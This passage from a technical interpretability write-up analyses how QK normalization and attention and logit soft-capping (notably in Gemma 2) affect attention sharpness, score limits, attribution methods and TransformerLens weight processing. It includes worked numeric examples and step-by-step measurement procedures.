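| Lengths swapped | Rise in loss, plain | Rise in loss, full-width normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, all heads together | 0.017 | 0.00001 |
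| Keys, all heads together | 0.188 | 0.00012 |
| Queries, each head separately | 0.176 | 0.102 |
| Keys, each head separately | 0.769 | 0.628 |

In the plain model, wrong key lengths did four to eleven times as much damage as wrong query lengths. One likely reason is that only wrong key lengths can change the order of the scores.

The third row shows that how sharply each head attends still varies from token to token in the full-width model, because each head's share of the fixed total length varies. Per-head normalization removes this variation too, except for what the gains restore. Tao and colleagues did not test a per-head model.

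A rise in loss after swapping shows that a trained model uses the lengths, but the model could have performed as well if it had been trained without them. At 7 billion parameters, Tao and colleagues' plain model had a validation loss of 2.89 and an average accuracy of 55.9 percent on eight tasks, compared with 2.90 and 55.5 percent for their normalized model. At 190 million parameters, the normalized model had the lower loss, 4.10 compared with 4.19.

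### Two designs that keep some length information

Govindarajan and colleagues propose QUEST, which normalizes only the keys. It scales each key to length one, leaves queries unchanged and drops the division by sqrt(d_h), so the score is |q_i| cos θ_ij. For a given query, the angle alone determines the order of the keys, and the query's length still controls how sharply the head attends.

QUEST also makes attribution easier because the score is linear in the query again. Only key-side removals change a divisor, so the query-side terms from the previous section both sum to the score and predict the effect of removing part of the query.

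Evidence that QUEST performs better is strongest for images. In a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it reached 73.4 percent accuracy, compared with 72.6 for plain attention and between 71.6 and 72.5 for three ways of normalizing both sides. The results for text are mixed:

| Language model | Plain | Queries and keys normalized | QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million parameters, Govindarajan and colleagues | 28.9 | 28.6 | 28.5 |
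| 190 million parameters, Tao and colleagues | 122.8 | 111.8 | 116.1 |

The numbers are perplexities on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and are comparable only within a row. Plain attention comes last in both comparisons, but keeping a language model's query lengths helps in only one of them.

Govindarajan and colleagues also built a toy task in which one vector in a sequence comes from a different distribution and marks the answer. Half the training examples contained an easier but unreliable cue. QUEST learned the correct rule in 58 percent of runs, while models with both sides normalized almost never did. The researchers attribute these failures to losing the length of the answer vector. But QUEST also discards key lengths, so that can't be the whole explanation. The ability to sharpen attention through the query may matter more.

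Tao and colleagues propose QK-MAP, which converts each input into sines and cosines at learned frequencies before building queries and keys. The vector of sines and cosines has a fixed length, but its entries change with the size of the input and so preserve information about it. QK-MAP had the lowest validation loss at every scale they tested, including 2.86 at 7 billion parameters. Its circuits are harder to analyze than those of QK normalization because, although the score is bilinear in the sines and cosines, a feature in the residual stream affects the score through a nonlinear function of everything else in the stream.

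### The largest possible score

With per-head normalization and gains of one, a score is sqrt(d_h) times a cosine, as shown earlier, so it can't exceed sqrt(d_h).

Learned gains weight the coordinates. Without rotary encoding, and with u and v as the query and key after division by their RMS but before the gains,

s = (γ_q,1 γ_k,1 u_1 v_1 + … + γ_q,d γ_k,d u_d v_d) / sqrt(d_h), where d = d_h

The score can't exceed sqrt(d_h) times the largest absolute product of a coordinate's query and key gains. With rotary encoding, a safe limit multiplies each plane's largest query gain by its largest key gain and uses the largest of these products instead.

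A single large gain can make this limit very loose. Suppose d_h = 128 and all gains are 1, except at one coordinate where the query and key gains are both 4. The limit rises from 11.3 to 181, but only a query and key that both lie entirely along that coordinate can reach it. Two identical vectors whose coordinates are all equal in size score 12.6. *QK-Normed MLA* approximates the length of a typical normalized query by the length of the gain vector, which is 12.0 in this example, compared with 11.3 when all gains are 1.

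Full-width normalization fixes the total length across heads. One head could in principle hold all of it, leaving nothing for the others. With H_q query heads and H_k key heads, the limit with gains of one is

sqrt(H_q H_k) · sqrt(d_h)

| Normalization, with d_h = 128 | Largest possible score |
|---|---|
| Per head, gains of one | 11.3 |
| Per head, every query and key gain sqrt(2) | 22.6 |
| Full width, 32 query heads and 8 key heads, gains of one | 181 |
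| Full width, 32 query heads and 32 key heads, gains of one | 362 |

Under full-width normalization, the heads can't all reach the limit for the same token. If they share the length equally, each is limited to 11.3, the same as under per-head normalization.

### How much attention one token can get

A score limit matters only in relation to the number of competing keys. Suppose one key points in exactly the same direction as the query and the other n - 1 keys are perpendicular to it. With gains of one, the top weight is

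exp(sqrt(d_h)) / (exp(sqrt(d_h)) + n - 1)

Doubling every score, for example by setting all query and key gains to sqrt(2), squares the exponential:

| d_h | Number of keys | Top weight, gains of one | Top weight, scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 42 percent | 99.95 percent |
| 128 | 4,096 | 95 percent | Over 99.99 percent |
| 64 | 131,072 | 2.2 percent | 98.5 percent |
| 128 | 131,072 | 38 percent | Over 99.99 percent |

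A normalized head with gains of one can therefore pick out a single token in a short context but fail to do so in a long one. This may contribute to the lower long-text scores that Bertsch and colleagues found with QK normalization, although their experiments did not isolate the cause. Moderate gains remove the limit in this example. The example also assumes that the other keys are perpendicular to the query. The top weight is higher if they point away from the query and lower if some are close to the best key.

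Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, ran into this problem when they replaced dot products with cosines. Without any scaling, a perfectly aligned key among 4,096 would get 0.07 percent of the attention. They therefore multiplied the cosines by a learned number g, with the starting value

g_0 = log2(L^2 - L)

where L is a length that 97.5 percent of the training sequences don't exceed. Their translation data had L between 72 and 79, so g started between 12.3 and 12.6. That is close to the 11.3 of a current head with d_h = 128 and gains of one. For sequences of 4,096 tokens, the same rule would give 24, about twice as much.

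*nGPT* (2024) derives a scale of sqrt(d_h) from the variance of the scores. The dot product of two random unit vectors has a variance of about 1/d_h, so multiplying the dot product by sqrt(d_h) brings the variance to about one. The RMSNorm form of QK normalization has this scale built in. This scale keeps the typical spread of scores constant as heads get wider, but doesn't adjust for the number of keys.

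Henry and colleagues also compared attention maps from four heads with and without normalization, a comparison they describe as unsystematic. The normalized heads spread their attention more widely. This need not hold for other models, because the limits above allow a normalized head to be very sharp if g or the gains are large enough.

### Measured angles are far from perfect alignment

Real queries and keys rarely point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues were studying how much of a text's stored keys and values a model can discard, and for this they derived a bound on one token's share of the attention. Let P be the largest query length times the largest key length, divided by sqrt(d_h), so that no score exceeds P. If all cosines lie between a negative value a and a positive value b, every exponential in the softmax lies between exp(aP) and exp(bP), and no token can receive more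 than

exp((b - a) P) / n

of the attention over n keys.

They measured cosines after normalization and rotary encoding in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, which normalizes queries and keys. With the first token left out, most cosines were small, and the exponent in their memory bounds was about 0.6P in most configurations. For example, with b - a = 0.6, 4,096 keys, d_h = 128 and gains of one, P is 11.3 and one token can get at most 22 percent of the attention. Chen and colleagues put practical query and key lengths at around 15 to 20, which gives P between 20 and 35. At P = 20, the bound already exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer limits how much attention one token can get.

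These cosine ranges aren't hard limits, because Chen and colleagues set a and b at the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles, which leaves out the best-aligned 0.1 percent of pairs. With about 8,000 keys, that is an average of eight keys per query, and those may be the keys a sharp head attends to.

Queries and keys are also arranged differently in Qwen3. The cosine between the average query and the average key was between -0.15 and 0.07 at the four layers, compared with -0.58 or below in the two plain models. Normalization may be one reason. A component shared by all keys cancels in the softmax. In a plain head it can be large without shrinking the rest of the key, but in a normalized head it takes up part of a fixed length and leaves less for what distinguishes one key from another. However, this compares one normalized model with two plain ones, and the models differ in many other ways.

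### Gains can keep growing during training

Since the gains set the score limit, the limit can change during training. *QK-Normed MLA* reports that the largest attention score in a 400-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens grew at a slowing rate and then levelled off. The paper attributes the growth to the products of query and key gains, which can increase despite normalization.

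*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports a less harmless case of this growth, in models that predict missing table entries using labelled rows as context. In one development run with QK normalization, the gains and an additional learned query scale kept growing in the first layer of the main transformer. The training loss stayed almost constant, so it did not reveal the problem, and the gradient norm rose only later.

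Qu and colleagues suspect that a feedback loop increases the attention scale. When attention is spread out, the value vectors it averages partly cancel. Concentrating attention on a few rows reduces the cancellation and makes the head's output larger. If a larger output lowers the loss, training increases the attention scale again. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that normalizing the attention output also stabilized training, though it lowered accuracy in short runs.

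The released models have no gains after QK normalization. Each head instead learns one coefficient for a scale that increases with the number of keys, and weight decay pulls this coefficient toward zero. The run with growing gains also had an extra query scale, which multiplies the effect of the gains, so language models without one may be less prone to the problem. An analyst comparing two checkpoints of a model should still compute the score limit for each.

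### Attention sinks remain

An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives heavy attention from many queries regardless of its content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that in plain models, the first token's key is much shorter than other keys and attracts attention because it makes a small angle with the queries. Before the gain is applied, normalization leaves that angle unchanged and makes the key as long as the others. If the first key was half as long as the rest, its score would double relative to theirs. There is therefore no reason to expect normalization to remove sinks.

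Tao and colleagues measured the average attention to the first token in their 7-billion-parameter models, over all layers, heads and query positions and 11 kinds of text. The second column gives the share that completely even attention would produce:

| Context length | Even attention | Plain | QK normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12.68 percent | 22.53 percent | 21.11 percent |
| 64 | 7.41 percent | 14.84 percent | 14.31 percent |
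| 128 | 4.24 percent | 9.59 percent | 9.73 percent |
| 256 | 2.39 percent | 6.12 percent | 6.52 percent |
| 512 | 1.33 percent | 3.85 percent | 4.21 percent |

Both models have sinks at every length. The normalized model puts less attention on the first token in short contexts and more in longer ones. These differences are small, though, and come from one training run of each model on 20 billion tokens. Averages over all heads also don't show how strong the sink is in any one head. Chen and colleagues also treat the first token of Qwen3 8B as a sink, so they left it out of their cosine ranges.

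A second test by Tao and colleagues measured whether attention goes to relevant content. They inserted evidence into distracting text and compared how much attention the last token of a question gave to each. A higher ratio means a stronger contrast in favour of the evidence:

| Prompts | Plain | QK normalization | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of evidence | 0.272 | 0.238 | 0.338 |
| Two pieces | 0.352 | 0.318 | 0.426 |
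| Three pieces | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.506 |
| Mixed tasks | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.386 |

The normalized model had the lowest contrast in every row, though it nearly matched the plain model on prompts with three pieces of evidence. These results are the most direct evidence that normalization makes attention less selective. The prompts were synthetic, and the single-evidence ones were at most 600 tokens long. Tao and colleagues ran these tests to support their own alternative to QK normalization. The near-equal losses suggest that the lower contrast did little harm to the normalized model's ordinary predictions.

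### Measure the sharpness of one head

The weights give an upper limit, and a run of the model shows how close the head comes to it.

1. Compute the score limit from the gains, plane by plane if the model uses rotary encoding. In Gemma 3, add one to the stored gains first. Under full-width normalization, also multiply by sqrt(H_q H_k).

2. Run the model on text of the kind and length under study, and record `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`. For each pair of positions, compute the cosine and the product of the two lengths divided by sqrt(d_h). Report the cosines for the first token separately. A high score limit combined with small cosines means that the head has room to attend more sharply but doesn't use it on this text.

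3. Compute the entropy of each row of `hook_pattern`, which is -Σ A ln A over the attention weights A. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of attended positions. Weights of 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent, for example, correspond to about 2.0 positions.

4. Remove the first token, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, and repeat the calculation. A head that puts 90 percent of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 99 others has an effective number of 2.2. Without the first token, the number is 99. The first result alone would make the head look selective.

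5. Check whether differences in sharpness between tokens come from length or angle. Rescale all of the head's recorded queries to their average length, recompute the softmax and compare the entropies. Under per-head normalization, any change comes from the gains, apart from the effect of ε. Under full-width normalization, it can also come from how the heads divide the total length. Doing the same with the keys shows how much of a token's general pull depends on its key length.

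6. Compare heads or models only at the same number of visible keys, because even attention over more keys has higher entropy. To see how a head copes with longer texts, repeat the measurement at several lengths. If its cosines stay the same while its effective number of positions rises, the added keys are diluting its attention.

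## Handle capped attention scores

In a model that caps its attention scores but doesn't normalize queries and keys, such as Gemma 2, the raw score still splits exactly into pairs of features. The cap changes what the softmax does with that score. With a cap of 50, the change is small for raw scores around 10 and large for raw scores around 50:

| Raw score | Capped score | Cap slope |
|---|---|---|
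| 10 | 9.87 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 23.11 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 38.08 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 48.20 | 0.07 |

Negative scores have the same values with the sign reversed, and the same slopes.

### A temperature that depends on the score

Softmax weights depend on gaps between scores, and the cap shrinks some gaps much more than others. Two keys with raw scores of 50 and 60 have capped scores 3.6 apart, which reduces the ratio of their attention weights from about 22,000 to 37. Raw scores of 10 and 20 are also 10 apart, but their capped scores are 9.1 apart, so the ratio is still about 9,200.

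Dividing every score by a temperature T shrinks all gaps by the same factor and makes attention more even. Near any given raw score, the cap acts like a temperature of one divided by the cap slope. This temperature is 1.04 at a raw score of 10, 2.4 at 50 and 14 at 100. Rybakov and colleagues also describe capping as adaptive control of the temperature. In their example with 16 random scores, one position gets nearly all the weight when the scores span a range of 40. Applying a cap of 10 to the same scores gives weights close to those of scores that span a range of only 10.

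No single temperature reproduces the cap's effect on a whole row of scores. If three keys have raw scores of 60, 50 and 10, the cap shrinks the gap between 60 and 50 by a factor of 2.8 and the gap between 50 and 10 by a factor of 1.4. This spreads attention more evenly between the two high-scoring keys, while the low-scoring key still gets almost none. The cap also limits how much more attention one key can get than another high-scoring key. If a key has a raw score of 100, no other key can get more than about six times its attention.

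The capped score always increases with the raw score, so capping preserves the order of the keys except where rounding creates ties. In bfloat16, all raw scores above about 167 become exactly 50 after capping.

### Shared terms no longer cancel

Because a term shared by every key cancels in a plain softmax, analysts drop terms that depend only on the query, or subtract the mean from each row of scores. Under a cap, a shared term moves all the scores to a different part of the curve, where the gaps between them shrink by a different factor. The background section's scores of 9, 8 and 6 show how much this can matter:

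| Added to every raw score | Raw scores | Capped scores | Attention weights (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 8, 6 | 8.90, 7.93, 5.97 | 69.9, 26.4, 3.7 |
| 50 | 59, 58, 56 | 41.37, 41.05, 40.38 | 47.7, 34.6, 17.7 |
| 100 | 109, 108, 106 | 48.74, 48.69, 48.58 | 35.7, 33.9, 30.4 |
| -50 | -41, -42, -44 | -33.75, -34.29, -35.32 | 55.8, 32.6, 11.6 |

Without the cap, all four rows would have weights of 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent.

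For a small shared change, the effect follows from the cap slopes. Write σ_j for the cap slope at key j's raw score and A_j for the key's attention weight. If every raw score rises by a small amount δ, then A_j changes by approximately

δ · A_j · (σ_j - Σ_m A_m σ_m)

The sum is the attention-weighted average slope. A key gains weight if its slope is above this average and loses weight if it is below. When all the scores are positive, the top key has the lowest slope, so a shared increase reduces its attention. In a plain head, every slope is one, so the expression is zero.

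Shared terms come from anything the keys have in common, such as a key bias, which adds its product with the query to every score. Franco and colleagues write out the full score for a model with query and key biases and rotary encoding. The rotation stays inside the product of the query and the key bias, so that product varies with the distance between the tokens. Only its average over the keys cancels, even in a plain softmax. Franco and colleagues treat Gemma 2 as having no such biases, but its keys can still share an average vector, which has the same effect as a bias.

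The shared part can be large. In the two plain models that Chen and colleagues measured, the average score was well below zero. The shared part doesn't affect attention in those models because they have no cap, but it would in a capped model.

A component in an earlier layer can therefore change how sharply a capped head attends without favouring any key over another. Subtracting row means from the raw scores removes the information needed to see this effect. Subtracting row means after the cap is safe because the softmax ignores a constant added to all the capped scores in a row.

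### What a weights-only reading assumes

An analyst can interpret attention heads in Gemma 2 from weights and features alone. For layer 13 of the 2B model, for example, they can take the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 12, multiply them by the norm's gain, pass them through W_Q and W_K, and list the pairs with the largest dot products. This method leaves out the cap, and its simplest form also leaves out the rotary encoding.

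Leaving out the cap doesn't change which of two raw scores is higher, but it treats equal differences between entries as equal differences in attention. This is approximately true only while the raw scores are small. The table can't show whether they are, because it gives each feature a standard size and scores each pair in isolation.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing sizes. According to *Gemma 2*, the 2B model has a residual stream of 2,304 coordinates and heads with d_h = 256. After RMSNorm and before the gain, the stream has length sqrt(2304) = 48. Suppose a query feature and a key feature, each of length one, have a table entry of 0.33. The raw score they produce depends on how much of the stream's squared length each one supplies:

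| Share of squared length, on each side | Raw score from this pair | Cap slope at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4.8 | 0.99 |
| 50 percent | 23.8 | 0.80 |
| 100 percent | 47.5 | 0.45 |

In practice, a score also includes terms from many other feature pairs, and the slope depends on the total. If this pair's features are small but other terms bring the raw score to 60, the slope for this pair is 0.31.

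The autoencoder's bias vector gives a rough estimate of that total. The bias approximates the average residual stream, so computing both the query and the key from it, with the rotary encoding included, gives a typical raw score at each distance. These scores show whether a head prefers nearby tokens. If the head is capped, they also indicate where on the curve its scores lie, provided the analyst applies the norm's divisor and the attention scale. The analyst still has to run the model to confirm the estimate.

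### Split the raw score, then carry the result through the cap

Suppose a raw score of 60 is the exact sum of three terms, 40, 15 and 5. The softmax receives the capped score of 41.7, so the terms don't add up to its input. Multiplying a term by a slope of the capping function converts it to capped units. The local slope, 0.31 at a raw score of 60, is accurate for small changes. The secant slope between the scores with and without the term gives the exact effect of removing it.

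| Term in the raw score | Fall estimated from the local slope | True fall in the capped score | Secant slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.2 | 22.7 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.33 |

The local estimate is 8 percent too low for the smallest term and 46 percent too low for the largest. The cap's slope increases as the score moves toward zero, so the local estimate always understates the effect of removals that bring a score closer to zero and overstates the effect of changes that push it further out.

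The true falls add up to 30.2, less than the capped score of 41.7, because each removal starts from the flat part of the curve. If the parts must sum to the capped score, the analyst can multiply each one by 41.7/60, which gives 27.8, 10.4 and 3.5. Like frozen-denominator attributions under QK normalization, these figures are shares of the score, not the effects of removals.

Since attention depends on gaps, it is often more useful to explain why one key beats another. For keys j and m,

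cap(s_ij) - cap(s_im) = σ̄ · (s_ij - s_im)

where σ̄ is the secant slope between the two raw scores. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights. Multiplying each term's contribution to the raw gap by σ̄ therefore splits this logarithm exactly. For raw scores of 60 and 50, σ̄ is 0.36. If one feature pair contributes 12 to the raw gap and another contributes -2, their shares of the capped gap are 4.3 and -0.7, which sum to 3.6. A shared term gets a share of zero in this split but still affects the result through σ̄, so σ̄ should appear next to the shares.

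Removing a term from the query changes the raw score of every key, and each key has its own secant slope. The simplest way to get the new attention pattern is to subtract the term's contribution from each raw score, apply the cap to the whole row and recompute the softmax. This doesn't require running the model again.

The ACC++ method of Franco and colleagues already recomputes the softmax after each removal. But their equations for attention weights apply the softmax directly to the bilinear scores, with no cap, even though Gemma 2 2B is one of the models they trace. An implementation that follows those equations would give no credit to a piece that adds the same amount at every position. It could also stop removing pieces too early. For example, if a key has a raw score of 100 and its one competitor has 60, then without a cap the key's weight falls to 10 percent once its raw score has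 dropped by 42.2. With a cap of 50, the raw score has to drop by 46.5. Applying the cap in both the attribution step and the removal loop would fix both problems. How much this would change their Gemma circuits depends on how large the raw scores are.

### Gradients understate effects at saturated scores

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing one activation with its value from another prompt. It multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient of the model's output, which avoids a separate run for every replacement. The estimate is good only where the output changes roughly linearly between the two values.

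Attribution patching often fails for queries and keys, even in models without a cap. *AtP* (2024) found that it misses important ones when the softmax is saturated. A cap adds a second function that can saturate, so the gradient with respect to a raw score contains the product of the softmax derivative and the cap's slope.

For example, suppose a head attends to two keys with raw scores of 100 and 50. The higher-scoring key receives 99.996 percent of the attention. A patch that lowers its raw score to 40 reduces its share to 0.8 percent. The gradient-based estimate is a fall of only 0.02 percentage points, because the softmax derivative is 0.00004 and the cap slope is 0.07.

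In this example, the gradient would be even smaller without the cap, so the cap isn't the main cause of the small gradient. In a plain head with the same raw scores, the softmax derivative would be about 2 × 10^-22. The cap narrows the gap between the keys' scores, which makes the softmax less saturated, and this more than offsets the cap's own low slope.

The cap alone causes the error when several keys have high scores. With raw scores of 109, 108 and 106, each key gets about a third of the attention and the softmax derivative is close to its maximum, but the slope of the cap at 109 is only 0.05. If a patch lowers that raw score from 109 to 49, the capped score falls by 11.1, while the gradient predicts a fall of 3.0. Checking only for saturated attention weights would miss this head because its attention is spread almost evenly.

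The remedy in *AtP* also works for capped heads. It recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. This takes about as much compute as the model's ordinary attention step. In Gemma 2, the recomputation has to include the cap, so the cap needs no linear approximation.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) offers a different remedy, for a problem it calls attention self-repair. When one position loses attention, the softmax shifts that attention to other positions. If those positions carry the same information, the output hardly changes, and the gradient can vanish even for an influential score. The method adjusts the temperature in the softmax gradient to approximate changing several scores at once. This helps with the softmax but doesn't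 change the cap's slope, so a raw score of 100 would still have its gradient multiplied by 0.07.

The size of this error at Gemma 2's attention cap is unknown. The closest measurement is for the output cap, where *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also found gradient estimates below the exact effects.

### How close Gemma 2's heads come to the cap

All of this matters only if raw scores get large. A search found no published measurement of how often they do in Gemma 2.

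*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) has the nearest figures, for the first generation of Gemma, which had no cap. The researchers ran the models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and recorded the spread of scores, from lowest to highest, across all attention heads:

| Model | Smallest spread | Average spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, first generation | 2.28 | 5.69 | 14.78 |
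| Gemma 7B, first generation | 0.09 | 5.82 | 32.74 |

The effect of a cap of 50 depends on the level of the scores as well as their spread. If scores like these were centred on zero, the cap would hardly matter, because even the largest spread would reach only about 16 in either direction, where the cap's slope is 0.90. Scores from 50 to 56 also have a typical spread, but the cap shrinks every gap between them by about 60 percent. Gemma 2's scores may also differ from its predecessor's because it was trained with the cap, which removes part of the penalty for large raw scores.

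### Gemma 2 without its attention cap

Removing the cap from the trained model gives indirect evidence of whether raw scores come near it. Removal would change almost nothing if no head's raw scores came near 50, but it would make attention much sharper if several high-scoring keys competed near the cap. For example, the ratio of attention weights between keys with raw scores of 60 and 50 would rise from 37 to 22,000.

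Before releasing Gemma 2, Google tried removing the attention cap because common versions of FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention, could not apply one at the time. The first version of *Gemma 2*, dated 27 June 2024, says that Google had removed the cap from libraries that used FlashAttention, including Hugging Face's Transformers. It reports that the quality of generated text was "minimally impacted" across most evaluations, but that some tasks might still suffer slightly. It gives no scores, and the later version of the report omits the passage.

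Hugging Face had worse results without the cap, at least for the largest model. Its release note *Make sure we have attention softcapping for "eager" GEMMA2 model* calls the cap "a must", mostly for the 27B model. The release restored the cap after a coding error had dropped it. "Eager" is the library's slower, plain implementation of attention. A staff member, lysandre, then made it the default for the 27B model in *Default to 'eager' attention implementation*, blaming most of the problems with Gemma 2 on the faster implementations. A reply in the same discussion told users they would have seen bad results without the cap.

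These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Google's summary doesn't separate the model sizes, and an average over many evaluations can hide failures in one of them. The problems with the 27B model suggest that some of its raw scores are large enough for the cap to matter. We can't tell from these problems which heads are responsible, and none of the accounts compares short prompts with long ones. Even if quality didn't change, a particular head's behavior might have, since a circuit can change without visibly affecting benchmark scores.

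The episode also affects interpretability experiments, because an analyst who loads Gemma 2 through an implementation without the cap is studying a different model from the one Google trained. The analyst can tell whether the cap is applied by comparing a few recorded scores with the cap formula, as described earlier.

### Measure the cap's effect on one head

Since published figures are lacking, the analyst has to check each head on the text under study:

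1. Recover the raw scores from the rotated queries and keys. Use the attention scale in the model's configuration, which need not equal sqrt(d_h).

2. Choose a slope threshold and count the raw scores beyond it. With a cap of 50, the slope drops below 0.9 at a raw score of 16.4 in either direction, below 0.8 at 24.1, below 0.5 at 44.1 and below 0.1 at 90.9.

3. Repeat the count for keys that receive at least 1 percent of the attention, with or without the cap. A key at -80 has a slope of 0.15, but if other keys score around 10, it gets no attention either way and shouldn't count as evidence that the cap matters.

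4. Compute the softmax of the raw scores and compare it with the model's attention pattern. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the share of attention that the cap moves. For raw scores of 59, 58 and 56, it moves 23 percent. If the share is close to zero on all the prompts, the methods for plain heads apply with little error.

5. If the share is larger, split the raw scores into feature pairs, including the terms shared by all keys. Use the local slope for small changes in a feature. For removals, apply the cap to the new raw scores and recompute the softmax.

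6. Test the shared terms separately by replacing them with their average over many queries and recomputing the row. Any change in the attention pattern is due to the cap, because a plain softmax would give the same weights before and after.

7. Confirm the important effects in the running model with the cap switched on. An edit at `hook_q` or `hook_k` passes through the cap, while an edit at `hook_attn_scores` changes the capped score directly. Subtracting a raw contribution of 15 from a capped score of 41.7 would lower it to 26.7, when removing the same contribution before the cap lowers it only to 35.8.

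## Attribute output logits when the final logits are capped

Gemma 2 caps its output logits at 30. Direct logit attribution still splits the raw logits exactly into contributions from each component. But the model computes probabilities from the capped logits, and a component's contribution to a raw logit can differ greatly from its effect on a probability.

### Equal raw differences can give different odds

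Suppose two candidate tokens have raw logits of 42 and 36. The capped logits are 26.56 and 25.01, so the cap shrinks the difference from 6 to 1.55. The difference between two logits entering the softmax is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, so the first token is 4.7 times as likely as the second. Without the cap, it would be 403 times as likely.

If a component adds 3 to both raw logits, their difference is still 6, and attribution of the raw difference gives the component zero. But the capped difference falls to 1.30 and the ratio to 3.7. The table shows the same pair at four levels, with probabilities that ignore all other tokens:

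| Added to both | Raw logits | Capped logits | Capped difference | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42, 36 | 26.56, 25.01 | 1.55 | 82.5 percent |
| 3 | 45, 39 | 27.15, 25.85 | 1.30 | 78.6 percent |
| -10 | 32, 26 | 23.65, 20.99 | 2.66 | 93.4 percent |
| -39 | 3, -3 | 2.99, -2.99 | 5.98 | 99.7 percent |

Without the cap, the first token would have a probability of 99.8 percent in every row.

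A large vocabulary can make the effect of a shared change much bigger. According to *Gemma 2*, the models' vocabulary has 256,128 tokens. Suppose one token has a raw logit of 42 and all the others have 10. After capping, the top token's probability is 98.9 percent. If a component adds 10 to every raw logit, the top token's capped logit rises by only 1.6 while each of the others rises by 7.8, and the top token's probability falls to 14.8 percent. Real logits are never this uniform, but a shared increase still moves probability from tokens on the flat part of the curve to tokens on the steep part.

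### The effect on log probability

Write r_v for the raw logit of token v, p_v for its probability and σ_v for the cap slope at r_v. Then

log p_v = cap(r_v) - log Σ_u exp(cap(r_u))

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If a component changes each raw logit by a small amount δ_u, each capped logit changes by about σ_u δ_u, and

Δ log p_v ≈ σ_v δ_v - Σ_u p_u σ_u δ_u

If δ is the same for every token, this becomes

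δ · (σ_v - Σ_u p_u σ_u)

As with capped attention weights, adding the same amount to every logit lowers the probability of tokens with a below-average slope. For the pair at 42 and 36, the slopes are 0.216 and 0.305. By the formula, adding 3 to both should lower the first token's log probability by 0.047, and the actual drop is 0.048.

The change in the log odds between tokens v and u is σ_v δ_v - σ_u δ_u, which can have the opposite sign to the raw difference, δ_v - δ_u. Suppose one component contributes 5 to v's raw logit of 42 and 4 to u's raw logit of 36. It increases v's raw lead by 1. Without it, the raw logits would be 37 and 32, and v's capped lead would be 1.66. The component therefore reduces v's capped lead by 0.11, to 1.55.

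### Centring the unembedding changes the predictions

Many analysts centre the unembedding matrix before they attribute logits. They average its rows over the vocabulary and subtract that mean from every row. This subtracts the mean raw logit at each position from every logit there, so it removes whatever a component adds equally to all tokens' logits. In an uncapped model, centring makes attributions easier to read without changing any probability, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

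In a capped model, centring moves the logits to a different part of the curve. If the mean raw logit at a position is 10, centring turns 42 and 36 into 32 and 26, and the first token's probability rises from 82.5 to 93.4 percent, as in the table's third row. If the mean is -10, the logits become 52 and 46, and the probability falls to 70.1 percent. The mean varies by position, so centring makes the model more confident at some positions and less confident at others. The top token stays the same, so a test that checks only the top token can easily miss the error.

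The analyst can still centre the contributions outside the model by computing each component's average contribution over the vocabulary and subtracting it from that component's contribution to each token. The average should be reported in its own column because it affects the probabilities under a cap.

### How TransformerLens loads Gemma 2

The usual loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, centres the unembedding by default but makes an exception for capped models. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the code checks whether the output cap is positive. If it is, the code logs a warning that a cap is not invariant to an added constant and turns centring off. Other ways of preparing the weights behave differently:

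| Method | Centring in a capped model |
|---|---|
| `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` | On by default, but turned off with a warning |
| `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing` | Off |
| `load_and_process_state_dict` and `process_weights_` | On by default, with no check of the cap in either method |
| `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers` | None, because it leaves the weights as Hugging Face publishes them |
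| `enable_compatibility_mode` on a TransformerBridge | On by default, but turned off with a warning |

The two methods in the third row are the most likely source of mistakes. TransformerLens recommends `process_weights_` for people who train a HookedTransformer and then want to analyse a cleaner version. Anyone who does this with a capped model should pass `center_unembed=False`.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the mode for direct logit attribution and the logit lens. It lists centring as on by default and notes that centring doesn't affect the top token, but it doesn't mention that the code turns centring off when the configuration field `output_logits_soft_cap` is positive. The code treats a missing field as no cap, so the field should read 30 for Gemma 2 before the analyst enables the mode.

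A direct test is also worthwhile because the test run behind the HookedTransformer listing did not execute the line that applies the output cap or the lines that turn centring off. The analyst can run one prompt through the original and processed models and compare the log probabilities of several tokens, since comparing only the top token would miss the problem.

Because of the exception, attributions from Gemma 2 under default settings include the amount a component adds to every token's logit, while attributions from an uncapped model omit it. A component in Gemma 2 can therefore have a large attribution to a token merely because it raises every logit. Subtracting the vocabulary average outside the model, as described above, makes the two sets of raw attributions comparable.

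The library's `logit_attrs` function attributes raw logits, before the cap. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) shows that it computes frozen-denominator attributions. Given a second token, it attributes the difference between the two logits. HookedTransformer, however, returns capped logits and computes the loss from them. In the first example, the attributions would sum to 42 while the model returned 26.56. Both numbers are correct, and applying the cap to the sum should reproduce the returned logit.

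The calculation also needs unembedding weights that include the final norm's gain. The unprocessed weights of a TransformerBridge don't include it, so they give wrong attributions whether or not the logits are capped.

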